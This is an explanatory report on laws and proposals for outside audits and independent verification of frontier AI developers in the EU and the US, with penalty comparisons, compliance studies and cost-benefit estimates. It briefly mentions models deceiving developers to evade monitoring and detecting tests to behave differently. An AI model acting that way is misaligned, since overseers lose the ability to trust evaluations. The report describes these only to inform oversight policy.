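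The European Commission has stronger powers than the evaluators. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, ask for access to the model, including its source code, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

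### Disclosure in California and New York

In the United States, AI developers' legal duties to disclose and to be checked come from three states. At the federal level, President Trump created a voluntary review process for new frontier models by executive order in June 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and place the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

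California's SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in effect in December 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

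The law does not require developers to use outside evaluators. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties, but the law sets no minimum for that approach. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier proposals would have made third-party audits compulsory. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and a developer at the revenue threshold would take in that much in less than a day.

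*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes quickly. It says the law relies on companies to design and disclose their safety practices, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. But SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to test a model or inspect a company's records. The state would have to learn of a false statement from an incident report, a whistleblower (whom the law protects) or an investigation by the Attorney General. The report itself says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

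SB 53 includes some checking after release, because developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. However, stolen model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The legislative analysis lists this narrowing among the amendments. A hip implant registry built on the same principle would record a faulty implant only after it had disabled a patient. No injury is required if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

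New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version follows California's law and requires no audit, although MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists third-party review of the safety plan among the bill's requirements. Governor Hochul had objected that the original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

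New York's enforcement may still be stronger than California's. According to Davis Polk, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will administer the act. The department can both make and enforce rules. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

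### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. The audits do not begin until 1 January 2028.

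The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would disqualify an auditor. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified auditors at first, because accountants may lack expertise in AI safety and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

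The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may forbid copying or restrict note-taking. The act does not mention access to the model or interviews with staff, although an auditor could argue that the audit requires both.

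The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and the report itself, with redactions to protect such things as trade secrets and public safety. An Illinois developer that receives a bad report therefore cannot lawfully withhold all of it. This is an advantage over voluntary review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a developer that is free to leave a review can keep adverse findings from the public.

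State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy. The act exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from freedom of information requests. This suggests that legislators expected officials to see some full reports, but the act does not require the developer to provide them. Officials may therefore be unable to judge whether a redaction is justified, though the developer must describe and justify each one as far as secrecy allows.

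The audit also measures whether a developer complied with the framework it wrote for itself, rather than whether its product is safe, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed a weak framework in every detail. Under the act, the auditor is to recommend improvements when it finds material deviations, but the developer does not have to adopt them or respond. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, so a finding that it did so carries some legal risk, though a finding that the framework itself is inadequate carries much less.

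| Law | Who checks | What they can see | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Usually the provider; a notified body in some cases; authorities afterwards | Authorities can demand documentation and data | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models (now) | External evaluators, for developers that signed the code; the Commission | "Appropriate" access for evaluators; up to source code for the Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
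| California (now) | No required outside checker | Published documents; confidential summaries for the state | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | No required outside auditor; a state office enforces the law | Developers' published documents and incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois (audits from January 2028) | An auditor the developer hires | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

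### New York City's audits of hiring software

Nobody yet knows how well the Illinois audits will work, but since 2023 New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of AI software that scores or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

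The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women, the rates are 30 and 18 per cent, and the ratio for women is 0.6. American employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might face a lawsuit under anti-discrimination laws.

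In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit results and the required notices, much as a job applicant would. They found audit results for 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices for 13 (3.3 per cent).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human decision. An employer that says its recruiters make the final choice may therefore decide it doesn't need an audit. Some of the 391 may not have used such software. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

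In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Although these cases were unproven, the gap suggests that the department's checks were superficial.

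The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. This is weak evidence of compliance, because employers who ignore the law don't post the notice, and rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about software they were never told about. Complaints could also be misdirected. When state auditors called the city's helpline to ask about such tools, three quarters of the calls did not reach the right department.

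The penalties can add up to a large sum. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but each day of unlawful use counts separately, so the fines for a year could total more than $500,000. However, an employer has little reason to worry about them if it expects nobody to check.

Illinois avoids part of this problem by basing its audit duty on computing power and revenue, which leave a company less room to decide for itself that it is exempt. Large developers must also register with the state every year from 2027, and the state will publish a list of those registered. Anyone will be able to use that list to look for missing audit reports. But outsiders can't easily measure how much computing power went into a private model, and the law still depends on the Attorney General to bring a case.

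### What companies did about 179 findings

AI developers already receive many findings from outsiders without any law requiring an audit. Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined what happened to such findings in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026). They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

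Many findings need no response, such as a report that a model did well on a test, so Casper and colleagues narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings. Each was based on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might pose a credible safety hazard under frontier developers' own public safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand.

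They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding.

The definition is strict, and the 86 per cent does not mean that companies ignored that share of the findings. A company may have fixed a fault without announcing the fix, or announced it without crediting the outsiders who found the fault. It may already have been working on the same fault after discovering it independently. Companies can also have good security reasons for staying silent, and they had only a few months to respond to findings published in the summer of 2026.

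How much these explanations matter depends on how many findings the companies fixed without saying so. Some companies may well have done this, but outsiders have no way to confirm it. If companies quietly dealt with half of the 154, then 77 of the 179 findings, or 43 per cent, would still lack an adequate response. The unresolved share would fall below half only if they had quietly dealt with at least 65 of the 154.

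The 25 documented responses also call for some caution. The company documents its own mitigation, so the reader may have only the company's word that the mitigation works. Someone would have to repeat the original test on the changed model to find out whether the problem was gone.

There is little public evidence that governments acted where the companies stayed silent. Casper and colleagues documented some influence on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 per cent), and only one case involved binding action. A search of public records would miss any influence a finding had on a private conversation with a regulator or on a law passed years later.

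Casper and colleagues find little public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. They compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend similar formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up.

American transport law has a simple procedure of this kind. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. But when it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any part of it. A similar rule for AI developers would have given the public an answer for each of the 179 faults, and evaluators could then have tested whether the answers were true. It would not have forced the developers to fix any of the faults.

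## The argument for independent verification of AI, premise by premise

Several bills in the US Congress would require outside checks of the largest AI developers, and some would let the government block a model that fails them. The argument for such laws has five premises:

1. AI developers have reason and opportunity to overstate how safe or capable their models are.
2. Outsiders cannot tell from public information when a developer has done so.
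3. Well-designed third-party checks correct the problem.
4. AI is similar enough to the products from which people learned this.
5. The benefits of the checks exceed their costs.

If all five hold, lawmakers have good reason to require independent verification. A premise that is only partly true supports a narrower law.

The best-known design comes from Fathom, an American non-profit. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which government sets the safety outcomes and licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), compete to check whether AI systems meet them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would apply a version of this model to the largest developers.

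Some of the argument's main advocates would gain if it were accepted. Fathom has spent two years developing the IVO model and publicly promotes it. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works at AVERI, which promotes the kind of audit the paper describes, and his coauthors include staff of Fathom, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These advocates may well be right, but their claims about the value of verification deserve the same scrutiny as a maker's claims about its product.

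### Developers have reason and opportunity to overstate

An AI developer competes for customers and investors, runs most of the tests on its own models and decides which results to publish, so it has both a motive and an opportunity to overstate them. The evidence on whether developers often do this is mixed. Meta advertised a leaderboard score from a model it did not release, and METR found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, but neither case proves an intention to deceive. OpenAI's study of six models found that safety tests made the models look less safe than they were in real use.

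People who oppose compulsory audits can reply that companies already have strong reasons to be honest, because a developer that exaggerates will lose customers when they find out and may lose a lawsuit. This is a better reply for common faults than for rare ones. A programmer whose coding assistant keeps breaking things will notice within days and can switch to a competitor's. But a single customer is unlikely to notice a fault that appears once in 100,000 uses, so a company can keep a good reputation for years without fixing it.

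Lawsuits can hold companies to account more than concern for reputation does. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by 52 attorneys general that its platforms had harmed children. It admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and accept an independent auditor of its compliance (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The courts had been handling such cases since 2022, so the audit requirement came long after the alleged harm. Authorities can also demand internal records without an audit law. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents, but the agency had to know about the incidents first.

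Liability works worst for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the expected cost to the company is at most $500 million. The company would have a financial reason to refuse a $1 billion precaution that would prevent the full $5 billion of expected damage. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Compulsory insurance is the usual solution for smaller risks, since an insurer that has to pay will want evidence of safety, but no insurer could pay a $5 trillion claim. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle which AI risks ordinary policies cover.

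So reputation and liability may be enough for a transcription tool, but they are clearly not enough for a model that could help someone make a weapon. Some plaintiffs also seem to see lawsuits and outside checks as complementary. Florida, for example, has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

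### Outsiders cannot tell from public information

Brundage and colleagues argue that more disclosure cannot solve the problem by itself. Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or reveal whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some of the missing details, such as how a company protects its model weights, should stay secret, and others mean little to anyone but an expert.

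Open research, however, has a strong record. The Mount Sinai team that checked Theranos's blood tests, the West Virginia engineers who road-tested Volkswagens in California and the Michigan researchers who checked Epic's sepsis model all worked without the maker's help. They also published their methods, so other people could look for mistakes. A confidential audit gives outsiders much less to check. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, readers received its conclusion without most of the evidence. They had to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR deserves more trust.

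But all three of those teams could get hold of the product. People outside an AI developer cannot buy the models it uses only internally, get a public model with its safeguards switched off, or test how well the company guards its weights. The only possible outside check on claims about such things is a confidential audit. The FRONTIER Act reflects this by covering the risks from a developer's internal use of its models as well as from release.

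The premise is weaker for models sold to the public. Outsiders could verify many claims about accuracy or refusals if developers published every planned test and every score, kept dated versions available and promised not to sue researchers. Brundage and colleagues themselves recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research. These measures would cost little compared with an audit industry and would also help outsiders notice when an auditor had missed something.

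### Well-designed checks correct the problem

The strongest evidence for this premise is the Gujarat experiment, in which new rules on who assigned, paid and back-checked auditors cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent. It supports only well-designed checks, because the ordinary audits in the control group were often false even though the auditors had to be certified.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gave the classic account of how audits go wrong in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditing spread through British hospitals, universities and local government in the 1980s and 1990s. Power argued that it spread because it reassured people, though there was little evidence that it worked. After a scandal, people usually demand more audits. Auditors usually cannot examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's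 systems for controlling the work. The organisation may then set up a department to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, or its staff may start doing whatever is easiest to document. In both cases the audit goes well, but nobody learns whether the patients or students are better off.

Power was writing about the public sector and company accounts, but his description fits several cases in other industries. TÜV Rheinland, for example, approved the quality system of a company that was filling breast implants with the wrong gel. Power's description also fits the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which an AI company can earn without anyone measuring how its model behaves.

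Fathom says that IVOs would avoid this by examining the models themselves, which it calls an independent crash test. The June draft of the federal bill may have required them to do so. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is less clear. It defines an assessment as a review of whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and mitigation are adequate. An IVO would have a right of access to the developer's systems and staff, and would have to tell the government which benchmarks it planned to use, so it could certainly test models. But the definition would also allow an IVO to mostly read documents, as in the kind of audit Power describes.

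Some audits are more than a ritual, however, since the Gujarat plants became cleaner under the new rules. One useful test is whether the auditor would have reported something different if the product had been bad.

Even an honest report may achieve little. Miranda Bogen, director of the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wants standards for measurement, channels for reporting failed checks, a duty to fix the problems found, and a clear division of responsibilities. The Belfer Center found no documented, specific company response to 86 per cent of significant adverse findings, which supports this view.

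The FRONTIER Act contains some of these tools. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. IVOs would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold or edit it first. The IVO would also have to describe any material limitation on its access in the report, so a developer could not restrict access secretly.

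### Can a market discipline its own verifiers?

Under the July bill, a developer would choose and hire its own IVO, which brings back the problem of lenient auditors. The bill's main safeguard is that the government would revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. This would not apply if the IVO had already identified the failure and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. Fathom argues that this system creates a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

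That is plausible for harms that happen often. If an IVO certified customer-service chatbots, regulators could compare complaints about its clients' chatbots with complaints about other chatbots. It is much less plausible for catastrophes. Suppose an IVO has monitored five developers for four years without a disaster. By the rule of three, those 20 company-years are compatible with a risk of up to 15 per cent per company per year, even if each company-year counts as an independent trial. A careless IVO and an excellent one would probably have identical records, and regulators might be unable to tell them apart until a catastrophe happened.

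The exception in the revocation rule could also encourage defensive reporting. An IVO that listed every conceivable weakness, with a recommendation for each, would be well protected whatever happened later, but the developer would struggle to find the serious ones. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking IVOs to rank their findings and checking afterwards whether the ranking was any good.

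Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors. It would be a non-profit that could revoke accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Such a body could read auditors' working papers before a disaster happened. It could also have IVOs examine models with planted flaws, as researchers already do in auditing games, and find out within weeks which IVOs miss the most flaws. The July bill does not mention planted flaws, but it leaves the government broad power to write rules on licensing and oversight, so a regulator could probably add such tests.

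### False comfort

A weak check can do more harm than no check if people trust it too much. In the earlier blood analyser example, a clean result lowered the chance of a dangerous fault from 20 per cent to about 2.4 per cent if the inspection was strong, but only to 18.4 per cent if it was weak. If expected harm is proportional to use, the hospital could use the machine eight times as much after the strong inspection without raising the expected harm above its original level. After the weak inspection, using the machine about 9 per cent more would cancel the benefit.

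The risk of false comfort is a good reason to state how much assurance an audit gives, as Brundage and colleagues' four levels try to do. But it hardly counts against auditing itself, because without an audit buyers often rely on the developer's own system card, which can also give false comfort.

### AI is similar enough to other products

AI differs from blood analysers and diesel cars in at least three ways that matter for a verifier. There are few settled standards for what counts as safe enough, developers change AI constantly, and a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

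The lack of standards is the most serious of these. A laboratory can compare a glucose reading with a reference method, but under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. On a simple reading, a model with $100 billion in anticipated benefits could pass with a 2 per cent chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe, since 2 per cent of $5 trillion is $100 billion. An IVO that put the benefits at $50 billion would set the limit at 1 per cent, and one that put them at $200 billion would set it at 4 per cent. No measurement could show which IVO was right. The bill would therefore have private companies hired by the developer make a judgement about acceptable risk that most countries leave to governments.

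Constant change is a more manageable problem. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should state the assumptions they depend on and expire automatically when one of those stops being true. They would combine occasional deep reviews of what changes slowly, such as governance, with automatic monitoring of what changes quickly, such as the service offered to the public. The July bill requires an IVO to report at least every six months and to keep monitoring in between. If a developer made a significant change every two weeks, each report would cover about 13 versions of its system, so the monitoring would matter more than the report. The bill does not write testing methods into law, and the government would have to revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods had become obsolete.

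AI is the only product that can detect a test without anyone having designed it to, so the remedies that worked for cars only partly apply to AI.

However, many of the lessons from other industries are about how people behave, and they apply to any product, including AI. An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can dismiss it, and a maker that controls the records can leave out bad results. The older cases are therefore good evidence about how to choose, pay and oversee verifiers, but much weaker evidence that a verifier of AI will be able to measure what it needs to.

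### When governments do the checking themselves

Which kind of checker suits AI depends partly on which industries it resembles. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, nearly all of them American:

- airworthiness of civil aircraft
- approval of medical software
- authorisation of radio devices
- cybersecurity at nuclear power plants
- cybersecurity of the power grid
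- cybersecurity of government contractors
- audits of large online platforms
- audits of companies' annual reports
- risk monitoring of financial securities products

They divided each audit into three steps: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. They then asked who did each one. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

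Public involvement was greater in regimes with high criticality and in concentrated markets. Stein and colleagues rate a regime's criticality as high if failures could badly harm third parties, the risks are poorly understood, checking compliance is expensive and the auditor has to see sensitive information. Market concentration makes public involvement more practical because a government can examine three manufacturers itself more easily than 3,000.

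Advanced AI scores high on all of these. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that use a model's internal signals or weights. They think private firms under public oversight may be more efficient at black-box tests and at audits of governance and security, which other industries already know how to do. As a rough first approximation, they estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences.

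The study describes who does the checking but does not measure how well the checking works. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime is effective when the auditor's characteristics match the industry's conditions. The association rests on nine cases, which the researchers scored themselves, so it is suggestive at best. Classifying an auditor as public can also obscure who does the checking. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration is a public body with a large role in every step, yet it left much of the checking of the 737 MAX to representatives whom Boeing chose and paid.

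The recommendation is still a useful counterweight to Fathom's. It comes from researchers at Oxford and the Hertie School who were not promoting a verification business, although one of them, Robert Trager, is also one of Brundage's co-authors. It suggests that the government test the most dangerous abilities and private verifiers do most of the rest.

### The benefits exceed the costs

Audit fees would be small for the companies these bills cover. The July FRONTIER Act would require an IVO only for a developer that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years and taken in more than $5 billion. That is about $3.3 billion a year, so an audit programme costing $5 million a year would add about 0.15 per cent to the developer's spending. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion and had revenue above $50 million would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed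 their own safety framework. A $600,000 audit would add less than 0.2 per cent to their spending.

Those thresholds also largely address the objection that audits favour large firms. A $300,000 audit would be a significant expense for a start-up with $5 million in revenue, but the bill would not require one. Small firms could still face pressure to be audited if hospitals or insurers began to expect the same certificate from every firm. A cheap, narrow check of a particular product would then suit them better than an audit designed for a frontier developer.

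Delaying a release may cost a developer more than the audit fees. A developer at the $5 billion threshold takes in about $32 million a week. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, a two-week delay would cost about $6.4 million, more than the yearly audit programme, and users would miss any benefits of the model during that time. Delays can grow much longer when there are too few qualified certifiers, as happened under Europe's medical device rules. The July bill would not make developers wait for approval before each release, but some of the newer bills would.

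The benefits are much harder to estimate, and nobody has yet measured how much an AI audit lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose six developers each spend $5 million a year on audits, or $30 million in total, leaving out the cost of delays. To break even, the audits would have to lower the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 3 percentage points, or of a $100 billion disaster by 0.03 points. People who think AI could plausibly cause the larger disaster will readily agree that the audits are worth the money, but others will want evidence that audits prevent anything.

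### The designs on offer

Most of the proposals call for someone other than the developer to check its models. They differ on who should do the checking, who decides what is safe enough, and what happens to a model that fails.

| Proposal | Who does the checking | Who sets the standard | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | IVOs licensed by CAISI, the federal AI testing centre | CAISI | A court, if an attorney general asks |
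| FRONTIER Act (July version) | A licensed IVO that the developer hires | The bill, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Anthropic's proposal | A qualified outside evaluator, with safeguards against choosing a lenient one | CAISI | The government |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | An auditor that the developer hires | CAISI, for audit methods only | Nobody; the government advises |
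| Hassabis's standards body | An industry body | The same body | Depends on the powers it receives |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The government, whose approval every release needs |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The government | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Connecticut's pilot | Independent experts, for companies that volunteer | The state | Nobody |

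In its comparison of the June proposals, Fathom points out that if the government sets only the audit method, as OpenAI's blueprint suggested, auditors can follow it perfectly without anyone having decided what result would be too dangerous. Fathom also called OpenAI's version the weakest on independence, because a developer would hire its own auditor instead of using a government-licensed one. Licensing does not fully solve this, since under the July FRONTIER Act the developer still chooses among the licensed IVOs instead of being assigned one at random.

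OpenAI's position has since changed. On 10 September, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company wanted compulsory testing, independent assessment and evaluation "gates" before deployment. Days later OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This counts against the view that developers support verification only when it has no force. But the July bill would also have benefited developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), it would have stopped states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, and was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois.

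In July, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The Authority is a private organisation that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them under government supervision. Rubio-Licht reported in September that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before deployment. An industry body could hire experts quickly and pay them well. But the companies it tests would also be its members, so its independence would depend on who appointed its board and whether a government agency could overrule it.

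The SAFE AI Act comes closest to direct testing by the state. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the current bills, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. That is a long time in AI, though the government may need it to hire hundreds of evaluators.

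### Where the proposals stand after the elections

None of the federal proposals is law. The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Over seven weeks, the draft's sponsors reworked parts of it into the FRONTIER Act. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the result an improvement that still needed "critical changes". The bill had three sponsors from each party and went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

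Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally signed on to the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three current proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. The other two are the MONITOR and SAFE bills, and only the SAFE draft has a Republican backer. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its compulsory audits.

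Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have comfortable majorities in the new Congress, but not the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, and they will be far short of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto. President Trump's administration has so far preferred voluntary commitments. Party leaders have not agreed on whether to create a special committee on AI.

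States may move faster, since Democrats also took full control of six more. The IVO model has made only a small start in the states so far. Fathom reports that Virginia ordered a formal study of it in April and that Connecticut authorised its voluntary pilot in May. The pilot could show whether independent experts can check AI products at a reasonable price and whether buyers care about the result. It will show less about compulsory checks, because a company that expects to fail can choose not to take part.

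The first large-scale use of outside auditors may instead come from the White House. In September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they have now agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January to put in place minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so an auditor could start a month before there are any standards to audit against.
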